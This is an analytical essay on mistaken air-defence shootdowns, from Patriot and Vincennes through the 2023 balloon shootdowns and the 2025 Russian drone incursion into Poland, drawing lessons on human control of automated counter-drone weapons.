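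### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any missile was launched. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could classify a target but not fire. This improvised safeguard depended on everyone remembering that the system could fire automatically once the launchers returned to ready.

On 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from near Karbala. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the jet and judged that it was a missile heading towards the battery. Central Command found that each report made the other crews more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy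 Jet* (2004). Patriot missiles shot down the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley writes that the missile track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If it processes an echo of a neighbouring radar's pulse as its own, the measured time is wrong, and an error of a tenth of a millisecond shifts the object's measured position by 15 km. A series of such errors could make a jet in level flight look like something falling steeply. Interference would also explain why the second battery did not help, since the errors of radars that interfere with each other are not independent.

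Interference might also have defeated IFF, because the system would not necessarily have matched a friendly reply from the jet's real position to a false track several kilometres away. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators were fooled. Riggs reported in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen similar false missile tracks earlier, so some people may already have known about the fault.

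Accounts differ on the final order. Central Command said that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, the tactical director, who was in charge, said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The two versions are compatible if the summary described the order by its effect. Hawley's is more useful because it explains how a launch could follow when the tactical director had not decided to fire.

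The official findings on blame are also hard to reconcile. Soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the published summary gave no details. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

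### What the inquiries recommended

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the cockpit should warn of every type of IFF failure. These fixes are cheap, and either of the last two would probably have alerted the Tornado's crew.

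The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused any damage. Patriot batteries also engaged two friendly aircraft. That is a low rate for the roughly 41,000 sorties coalition aircraft flew, but it is nearly one in five of the batteries' 11 engagements.

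The board blamed poor IFF, poor data sharing between air defence systems, and "largely automatic" operation that suited a heavy missile attack better than conditions with many friendly aircraft in the air. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It was plainly exasperated that Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in many exercises and nobody had found the will to fix it.

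More operator control would have helped the F/A-18 if it had stopped the launchers from firing on a poorly understood order. It would less clearly have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had a minute to decide and used that time. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that human control is worthwhile only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, know what is happening around them, and can question what the machine tells them. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the second, and arguably the third. In the F/A-18 shootdown in April, the tactical director either did not know what mode the batteries were in or forgot what that mode implied.

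Bode and Watts conclude that decades of automation have left air defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and they want a treaty to protect human control. But their case studies cover only failures, which can't show how often supervision works. Successes are harder to study because cancelling a bad engagement leaves no wreckage and rarely leads to an inquiry.

### Two airliners

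On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's captain decided to fire just under four minutes after learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

On the Vincennes, the crew's beliefs differed from the equipment's readings far more than in the Tornado case. The ship carried Aegis, an automated system that combines radar, displays and weapons control. Its recordings, which Navy investigators later studied, show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civil transponder code, but crew members in the combat centre reported that it was descending and speeding up towards them. One had also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters,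 probably because the operator had left the IFF equipment set to query the area around Bandar Abbas and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The Navy attributed the errors to stress and to crew members fitting the data to the attack they expected. Aegis showed the correct altitude, but the crew had to compare successive figures on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

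US officials at first publicly repeated the crew's mistake, saying the airliner had been descending and outside its air corridor. The United States later expressed regret without accepting legal liability, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Iran took the matter to the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice and did not launch a military reprisal. Fifteen days after the shootdown, it accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some Iranian leaders apparently thought the United States had fired on purpose and was about to enter the war fully. If that belief influenced their decision, a misreading of the accident helped end the war, though Iran was losing ground to Iraq by then and had other reasons to stop.

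An Iranian Revolutionary Guards missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq to avenge the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defences were on alert for a US counterattack.

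According to Iran's own investigation, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it to north, so its display was off by more than 100 degrees. The radar had detected a real aircraft, but the display showed it approaching from a direction no airliner would come from. The crew took it for a cruise missile, failed to get a message through to their command centre and fired without the required approval. Canada and Ukraine found the investigation inadequate, and there is no independent record of what the crew saw. If Iran's account is accurate, the equipment showed a false heading, but people made the other errors, including the decision to fire without approval.

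Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted shooting down the airliner, which set off protests in Iranian cities. It later offered $150,000 for each victim. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023. The confrontation with Washington was already easing on the day of the crash, when President Trump said Iran appeared to be standing down.

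### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years after the Tornado was shot down, the US Navy had a very similar accident. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes it in detail.

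The strike group had bombed targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis, who control much of the country, had replied sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles. The Gettysburg's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, and the people on watch didn't know it was down. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, had been out for about three hours earlier that night. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the system had tagged both jets as "unknown" instead of friendly, and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

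The equipment failed to show that the jets were friendly, but it gave no positive evidence that they were hostile. The crew inferred a threat from what they were expecting. The captain gave the order to fire, so this was a human decision made on bad data. Investigators judged it neither "responsible" nor "prudent" in TWZ's text, while Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) has "reasonable" in place of "responsible". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts more weight on poor integration and too little "forceful backup", meaning that nobody aboard challenged the captain effectively. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

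Stopping the engagement was as hard as preventing it. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain did not order a hold or a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report.

The Navy found that the IFF fault affected other ships, and it told reporters it had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis. In 2005, the Defense Science Board had asked for a permanent repair to friend-or-foe identification. By 2024 the equipment had changed, but ships were still shooting without knowing whether it worked.

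Two friendly-fire incidents in 2026 are less informative because neither seems to involve an automated ground battery. Three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on 2 March local time, early in the US war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reported that a US F-16 crashed in the Middle East on 4 December after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

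### Why no war followed

None of these errors alone started a war, but most of them provide little evidence about escalation risk because the people who died belonged to the side that fired or to its allies. Allies have strong reasons to accept that a shootdown was an accident. Britain and the United States shared evidence about the Tornado, and in March 2026 Central Command thanked Kuwait's forces in the same statement that announced they had shot down three jets.

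Flight 752 is also a weak test of whether a mistaken shootdown provokes retaliation. Most of the dead were Iranians or of Iranian descent, and the United States, the adversary Iran was worried about, had no losses to avenge. That leaves Iran Air 655, in which the United States killed hundreds of Iranian citizens. Iran held back, but it was exhausted after nearly eight years of war and had no good way of hitting the US Navy.

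Adding the Azerbaijani airliner shot down in 2024 brings the count to three, and none of the three shootdowns led to a war. Even if each had a 50% chance of starting one, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none did. Nobody sensible thinks the risk is that high, but the argument that it is low has to rest on governments' reasons for restraint, which differed each time. Prompt admission could be one of those reasons, but the evidence is thin, since Washington gave a false account in 1988 and Tehran denied everything in 2020, and war followed in neither case.

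### What carries over to small drones at home

The most transferable lesson is that a missing identification reply does not show that an aircraft is hostile. Patriot's software counted the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of a missile, and the Gettysburg's crew assumed that friendly aircraft would show up as friendly. Over a peaceful city, birds, balloons and many hobby drones never answer any query, so a counter-drone system that treats a missing reply as suspicious will flag nearly everything. The automatic shut-off on the laser tested at White Sands has the same weakness, because it relies on aircraft broadcasting their position. Operators need an on-screen warning when their identification equipment has failed.

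Broad target categories are dangerous, as they were in Kuwait, because a system with a catalogue of every attack drone in the world will find more matches than one set up for the threats around a particular base. The Cove, an Australian Army website, has applied the lessons of the Tornado shootdown to the NASAMS missile system that Australia is buying. It would be worth doing the same for drone interceptors.

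The order to bring launchers to ready is relevant to homeland defence procedures because soldiers, police and border agents may share a system they rarely use together. Each command should mean the same thing in every mode. A ceasefire also has to work within the time available. A fast drone might allow 72 seconds from detection, so the Gettysburg's five minutes would be too long, and the person who notices the mistake needs a way to stop the weapon directly.

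Other parts of the record apply poorly to counter-drone defence. The Patriot and Gettysburg crews believed a missile was about to hit them or the forces they were protecting, and waiting could have meant many deaths. Most unidentified drones over an American or European base are not attacking anything. A small drone that does attack usually carries far less explosive than a ballistic missile, so holding fire is less dangerous, and the case for an automatic mode is weaker than it was against Scuds. A swarm aimed at a fuel depot or a crowd would be an exception.

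The weapons also differ. Patriot can destroy a jet tens of kilometres away, whereas Merops is too slow to catch an airliner at cruising height. It could still reach helicopters, light aircraft and airliners on final approach, so the danger is concentrated around airports and at low level. If someone has arranged a contact beforehand, defenders at home can also telephone air traffic control, which the isolated battery in Kuwait could not do.

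On 28 September 2025, during a spell of drone sightings in Denmark, soldiers at the Borris range fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. A text message obtained by the broadcaster TV2 suggests that it may have been a passenger plane, according to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). The message contradicts the Danish defence command's account, and the question remains open. If the target was a passenger plane, the soldiers made the same error as the Vincennes crew, but in peacetime, over their own country and without an automated weapon.

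## The Chinese balloon and three unidentified objects over North America, 2023

In February 2023, American fighter pilots shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Less than a week later, they shot down three more objects in three days without knowing what they were; all three were probably harmless balloons. A president or prime minister approved each shot and pilots fired every missile, so no machine chose a target. But those leaders learned of the three objects partly because radar operators had changed their settings, and China's defence minister was refusing to talk to the Pentagon that week.

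### The balloon

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, learned of the balloon on 27 January, when it was north of the Aleutian Islands. It drifted across Alaska and western Canada and reached Montana, which has nuclear missile silos (Glesby and Lackenbauer, *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America*, 2025). General Glen VanHerck, who commanded both NORAD and Northcom, judged that the balloon posed no physical threat and saw no hostile intent, so he had no grounds to fire immediately.

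On 1 February President Joe Biden ordered the military to destroy the balloon as soon as it could do so safely. Commanders advised against a shot over land because the balloon was about 200 feet tall and its debris could have killed someone. They waited three days, studying the balloon, until an F-22 destroyed it at 58,000 feet, six miles off the coast. The debris fell into 47 feet of water, where divers could reach it. Republicans were scathing about the delay. Mitch McConnell, their leader in the Senate, said it "defies belief" that there had been nowhere to shoot the balloon down sooner.

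### Why more objects appeared

A radar can use the change in frequency of an object's echo to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding. Operators use this speed to discard slow echoes, which mostly come from birds and weather. VanHerck called the cut-off speeds "velocity gates" in a 12 February press briefing, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). FlightGlobal reported that other filters work on size and altitude. Balloons drift at the speed of the wind, so the gates that filtered out birds could filter out balloons too. NORAD had failed to detect four earlier Chinese balloons in real time, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023).

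After the fifth balloon crossed the continent, NORAD adjusted its radar filters to show smaller and slower objects, and then detected more objects. Biden later said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky.

Raising a radar's velocity gate, the speed below which it hides objects, removes harmless objects from the screen but also hides more real intruders. The gate works well when the two groups fly at very different speeds, as bombers and geese do. A spy balloon and a weather balloon both drift with the wind, so no speed setting will show one and hide the other.

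If a filter treats hostile and harmless slow objects alike, the El Paso calculation implies that the share of alarms that are real equals the share of slow objects that are hostile, which is tiny. Weather services launch nearly 1,000 balloons a day worldwide, a figure cited by a Chinese diplomat in Washington. Altitude might have been a better filter in this case, because the Chinese balloon flew far above the other three objects, but the next spy balloon could fly lower.

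NORAD could have looked at these extra objects without shooting at any. VanHerck said it had sent fighters after unexplained radar tracks for years, attributing some to birds or weather and never explaining others. He believed that neither of his commands had ever before used force against an airborne object over the United States. The threshold for firing had therefore fallen in the same week as the threshold for detection. The Pentagon said it judged each case on its merits and denied bowing to political pressure, but a week of ridicule over the first balloon probably had some effect.

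### Three objects in three days

| Date | Place and height | Who gave the order | Time from detection to shot | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Off South Carolina, 58,000 ft | Biden | 8 days | Chinese surveillance balloon |
| 10 February | Off northern Alaska, 40,000 ft | Biden | About a day | Unknown, perhaps a research or private balloon |
| 11 February | Yukon, about 40,000 ft | Trudeau and Biden | About a day | Perhaps a hobby balloon |
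| 12 February | Lake Huron, about 20,000 ft | Biden | 23 hours | Balloon, perhaps for weather measurements |

VanHerck could order a shootdown himself only if an object committed a hostile act, such as dropping a bomb, or showed hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into a position to attack. None of the four did either, so the decision went to political leaders, who had to weigh the risks to national security, other aircraft and people below.

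Radar detected the Alaska object on 9 February, and fighter pilots who inspected it concluded that nobody was aboard. Biden ordered it shot down because it was flying at an altitude airliners use, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary Air Force Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder Holds an On-Camera* (2023). The Pentagon did not contact China first because it did not know who owned the object.

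The Yukon object crossed from Alaska into Canada, so two governments had to agree on shooting it down. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said he had ordered the shot (MPR News, *The U.S. military shot down an unidentified object over Canada's Yukon territory*, 2023). Five days later, Biden said he had given the order for all three objects (The White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response*, 2023). Glesby and Lackenbauer describe a joint decision under the NORAD agreement, which would make both statements true. Both countries sent jets, and Canada's defence chief said whoever had the "first, best shot" could take it (The War Zone, *Secret Memo Raises More Questions About UFO Shootdowns Over Alaska, Canada*). Freezing rain delayed the Canadians, and an American F-22 shot the object down.

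The Lake Huron contact was much harder to track. Radar picked it up at 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on 11 February, in Canadian airspace about 70 miles north of the border, and it entered US airspace at 6 p.m. F-15s arrived at 7:04, shortly before dark, but had no data link to the ground radar and could not find it. The radar operators then lost it. The FAA had never tracked it, and NORAD called it an anomaly.

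Hours later an intermittent contact appeared farther east and moved towards Wisconsin. VanHerck thought this was probably the same object but could not confirm it. Biden approved a shot the next day, and an F-16 hit the object over Lake Huron at 3:42 p.m. with its second missile, after the first missed.

The Pentagon said it shot down the objects mainly because they flew at heights that might endanger airliners and because officials could not rule out that they were spying on sensitive sites. VanHerck and Melissa Dalton, the Pentagon official responsible for homeland defence, both said none posed a military threat. The aviation argument was reasonable while nobody knew how heavy the objects were, but it would be much weaker for a small hobby balloon. Hobbyists had not registered with the FAA the balloon that probably crossed the Yukon, because it was so small and they saw little risk to aircraft.

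### What the pilots had shot down

On 16 February Biden said that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers, and that nothing linked them to China's programme. Later evidence is uneven but supports this.

The object shot down over the Yukon may plausibly have been a 32-inch balloon belonging to the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, an amateur radio club. The balloon had been aloft for 124 days and was on its seventh trip around the world when the club lost contact with it. It last transmitted from off south-west Alaska, and its projected path crossed the Yukon. Scientific American called the evidence circumstantial and put the balloon's price at under $15, compared with about $400,000 for the missile. Search teams found no debris, so the object's identity cannot be confirmed.

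Canadian police found debris on the shore of Lake Huron, including a module from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment, but would not confirm that it came from the object (The War Zone, *Details About Search For Mystery Object Shot Down Over Lake Huron Disclosed*). Pentagon footage released in May 2026 is better evidence. It shows a roughly spherical object that has a line hanging below it and bursts when hit (The War Zone, *We finally see the mysterious object shot down by F-16s*, 2026). Searchers recovered nothing from the sea ice off Alaska, and the object shot down there remains unidentified.

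### Washington and Beijing

China at first sounded conciliatory. On 3 February its foreign ministry said the balloon was a civilian research airship that the wind had blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing the same day because of the intrusion, before the United States had fired on the balloon.

China's tone hardened after the balloon was shot down. It called the US response an "overreaction" and formally complained to the US embassy, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, immediately after the shootdown, CNN (2023) reported, but China refused. A defence ministry spokesman said Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere" and that China reserved the right to use "necessary means" in similar situations, according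 to Republic World. On 10 February, the day of the Alaska shootdown, the United States restricted exports to six Chinese firms it linked to the balloon programme.

The two governments remained in some contact. Dalton said on 12 February that there had been contacts about the balloons, and Blinken had a frosty meeting with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Munich on 18 February, two weeks after the shootdown. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, held longer talks with Wang in Vienna in May, and Blinken finally went to Beijing in June.

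Military contacts took longer to recover. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them in November 2023, but Austin did not hold substantive talks with a Chinese defence minister again until April 2024. The balloon was only part of the reason for the delay. China had already suspended several military channels in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the minister who replaced Wei was under US sanctions.

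China did not retaliate with force. It had lost an uncrewed balloon in another country's airspace, which was an easy loss to absorb. China's refusal of Austin's call is still worrying, because he requested it just when a defence minister might need to explain a mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the lack of dialogue complicated the White House's efforts to avoid further escalation.

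It helped that the US government did not blame China for the other three objects. VanHerck urged reporters not to attribute them to any country. Some politicians were less careful. Glesby and Lackenbauer note that Trudeau said there was "some sort of pattern" in the four incidents and never corrected himself. A senator from Alaska said the 10 February shootdown would help re-establish deterrence towards China, although China is not known to have had any connection with the object.

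### A thought experiment: the same week with an automatic interceptor

Suppose that in February 2023 NORAD had owned an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, like Patriot in its automatic mode, but with missiles that could reach an airliner's cruising height anywhere on the continent, which a Merops cannot do. Suppose also that it used the newly opened radar gates, and that its only rule was to fire at anything in US or Canadian airspace between 15,000 and 45,000 feet that did not answer identification queries and matched no flight plan.

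The Chinese balloon, at 58,000 feet, is above the weapon's altitude limit, so the weapon never fires at it. If the designers remove the limit and the gates are open by late January, the weapon destroys the balloon near Alaska, roughly as McConnell wanted. Americans in Montana never see it, and Blinken's trip might go ahead. But nobody has decided to destroy a Chinese aircraft, the White House has no explanation ready, and the debris may sink in much deeper water. The long delay in the real case had benefits and drawbacks, and the benefits weren't obviously greater.

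An autonomous interceptor would have shot down the Alaska object on 9 February, before any pilot had looked at it. The military relied on pilots' visual inspection to establish that nobody was aboard. A business jet that had lost all electrical power and was off its planned route could also satisfy the interceptor's firing rule.

In the Yukon case, an autonomous interceptor would remove the pause in which the American and Canadian governments could talk. It would probably fire over Alaska, or else over Canada without Canadian permission. The two allies had a joint command and would have resolved any resulting dispute. On a border with a hostile neighbour, skipping that conversation could be the most dangerous of the four omissions.

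An autonomous interceptor would have fired at the fourth object over land, possibly within minutes of the first radar contact. NORAD lost the track, stopped for the night and tried again in daylight. It worked with the FAA to clear the airspace, and VanHerck told the pilots to check for boats and aircraft before firing. Their first missile missed, so these precautions justified the delay.

Officials spent about a day on each of the three objects but still ordered it destroyed without knowing what it was. More time helps only if somebody uses it to get information that would change the decision, and in February 2023 nobody thought to ask balloon clubs whether the objects were theirs.

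Officials stopped shooting down unidentified objects after the third. Biden asked his staff for "sharper rules" to separate risky objects from harmless ones, and NORAD began checking hobbyists' websites, as Schogol (2024) reported in *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups*. NORAD now detects dozens of hobby and weather balloons every week, according to Glesby and Lackenbauer. In February 2024 its fighters intercepted one over Utah at 43,000 feet and left it alone after NORAD and the FAA agreed that it was no danger.

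The hypothetical weapon would keep firing until someone changed its rule or switched it off. Shooting down two dozen balloons a week would use nearly $10 million worth of missiles each week. Eventually one of the balloons would belong to another government, and the Chinese defence minister was not taking calls in the second week of February 2023.

Software would be more useful for checking who owns a balloon. It could compare a new track with the positions that hobbyists publish and with recent weather launches, allowing for the wind, much faster than an officer could find the right person to call. The Illinois balloon had stopped transmitting before it reached the Yukon, so the program would have had to predict its drift, as its owners had already done.

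## Russian drones over Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, with a war under way in neighbouring Ukraine, Polish commanders faced more than 30 Russian drones in seven hours. American officials, by comparison, had about a day to consider each of the slow objects they shot down in 2023. Polish and Dutch fighter pilots shot down three or four of the drones. This was the first known case of one of Ukraine's neighbours shooting down a Russian drone, and the most direct clash between NATO and Russian forces since Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Poland downs multiple Russian drones after ‘huge number’ enter its airspace overnight* (2025). The incident is more useful as evidence of how a government acts when it believes, on incomplete evidence, that a hostile neighbour has deliberately sent weapons into its airspace. It cannot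 show how an autonomous weapon would have behaved, because people made every decision to fire.

### Seven hours

The first drone crossed into Poland at about 11:30 p.m., during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, and the last at about 6:30 a.m. The fullest account is *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) ("30 drones flew into Poland in September 2025. Who directed the raid?"), which the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita published after military prosecutors closed their investigation. Investigators concluded from the flight paths that the drones had taken off from mobile launchers in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in occupied Ukraine. Several flew over Belarus on the way.

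Drone wreckage came down in five Polish provinces. One drone reached Mniszków, 300 km from the Belarusian border, and others fell within a few dozen kilometres of Warsaw after running out of fuel. Polish authorities closed the airspace over four airports, including Warsaw's main airport.

Prosecutors said in Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025) that most of the drones were Gerberas, cheap Russian aircraft that imitate the Shahed-136 and are meant to overload air defences. A Gerbera can also carry explosives, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. This makes it a useful decoy, because defenders can't tell an unarmed Gerbera from an armed one.

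Several of the basic facts changed over the following year:

| Question | Early account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| How many drones entered? | 19 airspace breaches, then 21 drones | More than 30, found at 27 places (October 2026) |
| Were they armed? | None of those first recovered near Lublin | Most were not, but several carried explosives (November 2025) |
| What hit the house at Wyryki? | A Russian drone | A missile fired at a drone (September 2025) |
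| Who fired the missile? | A Polish F-16 pilot | A Dutch F-35 pilot (September 2026) |

The count rose partly because people kept finding wreckage, including a Gerbera drone in an open-cast mine west of Warsaw as late as March 2026. The claim about explosives comes from Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz, Poland's Operational Commander. His account, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat*, contradicted the early impression that the raid was harmless. Prosecutors have not disclosed what the drones that pilots shot down were carrying.

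Critics thought the defence had performed badly. In *Russian Drone Swarm Exposes NATO’s Air Defense Gaps After Poland Incursion*, Litnarovych cited Politico's comparison between Poland, which shot down three of 19 drones, and Ukraine, which reportedly destroyed 413 of 458 in a similar raid. The later count of drones lowers the share Poland shot down from 16% to at most 13%.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Poland wasn't trying to destroy every drone. According to MILMAG, Klisz's command said he had decided to "neutralize" the objects that could pose a threat. Letting an unarmed decoy run out of fuel over a field is a good result if someone can tell it is unarmed. Polish commanders also had more time than the crew of a single base. Even at 140 miles per hour, which is fast for a medium drone, the flight from the Belarusian border to Mniszków takes 80 minutes.

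### The house at Wyryki

Klisz ordered pilots to destroy three drones flying near Wyryki, in eastern Poland. A Dutch F-35 pilot fired an AIM-9X Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, which hit the roof of a house and exploded. It damaged two cars and buildings belonging to three families, but nobody was hurt. wPolityce.pl's *I po sprawie! Rakieta walnęła w dom, a śledztwo umorzone* (2026) ("Case closed! Missile slams into house and the investigation is dropped") quotes the prosecutors' findings at length and attacks Prime Minister Donald Tusk's government.

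For several days, the Polish government blamed Russia for the damage. At the United Nations on 12 September, Deputy Foreign Minister Marcin Bosacki held up a photograph of the house as evidence that Russian drones had targeted Polish homes. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita then revealed that a missile from one of the defending fighters had hit the house. Bosacki later said he had learned this from the media after his speech. By 16 September, President Karol Nawrocki's office was demanding an explanation from the government, according to The War Zone's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16’s AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home*.

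That first correction was partly wrong, since it blamed a larger missile from a Polish F-16. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) ("The missile at Wyryki: why was the investigation classified?") says that the military did not know at first whether a Polish or a Dutch pilot had fired. The Polish and Dutch fighters carry the same missiles, and several pairs had been operating in the area.

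Whether the missile missed or malfunctioned is still not public. Sources told the news site Onet that it had a technical fault and turned towards the ground almost immediately after launch. The prosecutors' spokesman said only that the explanation might be in the classified part of the decision. Two other missiles missed their targets and landed on a farm plot and in woodland. At least three missiles therefore landed in Poland that night, while pilots shot down three or four drones.

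Prosecutors decided that the shot formally met the definition of the offence of endangering many people, but was not a crime because the commander and pilots had acted within their legal duties. They called the damage an "unavoidable collateral consequence" of a rapid response, as translated in hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house during Russian drone* (2026). The damage was less clearly unavoidable than that phrase suggests. General Roman Polko, a former special forces commander, told Rzeczpospolita that fighters and their missiles are not designed for shooting down drones and that accidents like this can happen when crews use them that way. He added that a drone left alone might have hit an arms factory or a block of flats in Lublin.

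### Probe, jamming or navigation error

Poland maintained from the start that Russia had sent the drones deliberately. Tusk said Russian actions were neither accidents nor mistakes. Fortune (2025) reported that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskiy also thought the flights were deliberate. When President Trump suggested that they might have been a mistake, Polish officials publicly disagreed.

Russia denied targeting Poland. Its representative at the United Nations said the drones used against Ukraine that night had a range of no more than 700 km and could not have reached Polish territory. He offered talks with Poland's defence ministry. Belarus instead said that jamming had thrown the drones off course and that it had warned Poland and Lithuania that some were coming.

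Russia's range argument is the easiest to dismiss, because the drones came down in Poland. Photographs of the wreckage match Gerberas seen in Ukraine over several years and one that came down in Lithuania in July 2025, according to the EBU's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace*. Belarus's explanation deserves more attention, since long-range drones do stray. In March and May 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at Russian oil ports ended up in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, probably because of Russian jamming.

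The case for a deliberate probe rests mostly on the number of drones. Justin Bronk and Justin Crump, two British analysts, told the BBC that the scale made it almost certainly deliberate. But a large group of strays is less surprising than it looks, because one powerful jammer can divert every drone that passes it. If each of the 458 drones instead had an independent 1% chance of straying into Poland, four or five would do so on an average night, and 30 would be practically impossible. A better argument for a deliberate probe is that Ukraine had been jamming Russian drones for years without sending anything like this number into Poland.

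Investigators also found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones. Euromaidan Press' *SIM cards in downed drones expose Russia’s months-long plan to target Poland* (2025) reported that Russian forces had been testing modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards since June, and treated this as evidence of planning. The cards suggest that Russia was interested in using mobile networks for communication, but a Polish card can also roam in Ukraine, so it does not prove that the drone was meant to cross the border. The lack of warheads is also ambiguous, because unarmed drones would suit a cautious probe but Russia also sends decoys on ordinary raids.

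According to Rzeczpospolita, investigators lean towards thinking that Russia was testing Polish procedures and trying to make Ukraine and NATO use up missiles. That seems the most likely explanation, but the evidence on motive is classified, and prosecutors closed the case without identifying who ordered or directed the flights.

### A response that suited both explanations

Tusk asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request if it believes its territory, independence or security is threatened. *Poland calls NATO meeting after downing Russian drones* (Hubenko, Ford and colleagues, 2025) described the request as a response to 19 airspace breaches. Article 4 commits the allies to talks, while Article 5, under which they treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, would have raised the question of fighting Russia.

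Polish officials were much more careful in their actions than in their words. Klisz's command called the incursion an "act of aggression", and Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski called it an attack on the territory of NATO and the European Union. Poland restricted flights along its eastern border and took the matter to the UN Security Council. On 12 September NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an open-ended operation to strengthen air defence from the Baltic to the Black Sea. When Polish aircraft took off again on 13 September because of drones over Ukraine, Tusk described the action as "preventive".

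Extra fighters and radars made sense whether Russia had planned the incursion or merely been careless, so Poland did not have to settle the question of intent before acting. But only a deliberate attack could have justified a NATO strike on the launch sites. If the drones had strayed, such a strike would have started the fighting by mistake.

Russia's denial probably helped limit escalation too. Having said that its drones could not have reached Poland, Moscow could hardly retaliate for their destruction. Warsaw also received a warning from Belarus, a hostile neighbour, during the incident, whereas Washington could not reach China's defence minister after shooting down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

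Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, argued that Putin becomes more aggressive the longer he goes without a strong response, and urged neighbouring countries to shoot down drones while they were still over Ukraine. Russian weapons entered Poland again, which is consistent with his argument but would also be expected in a long war fought close to the border.

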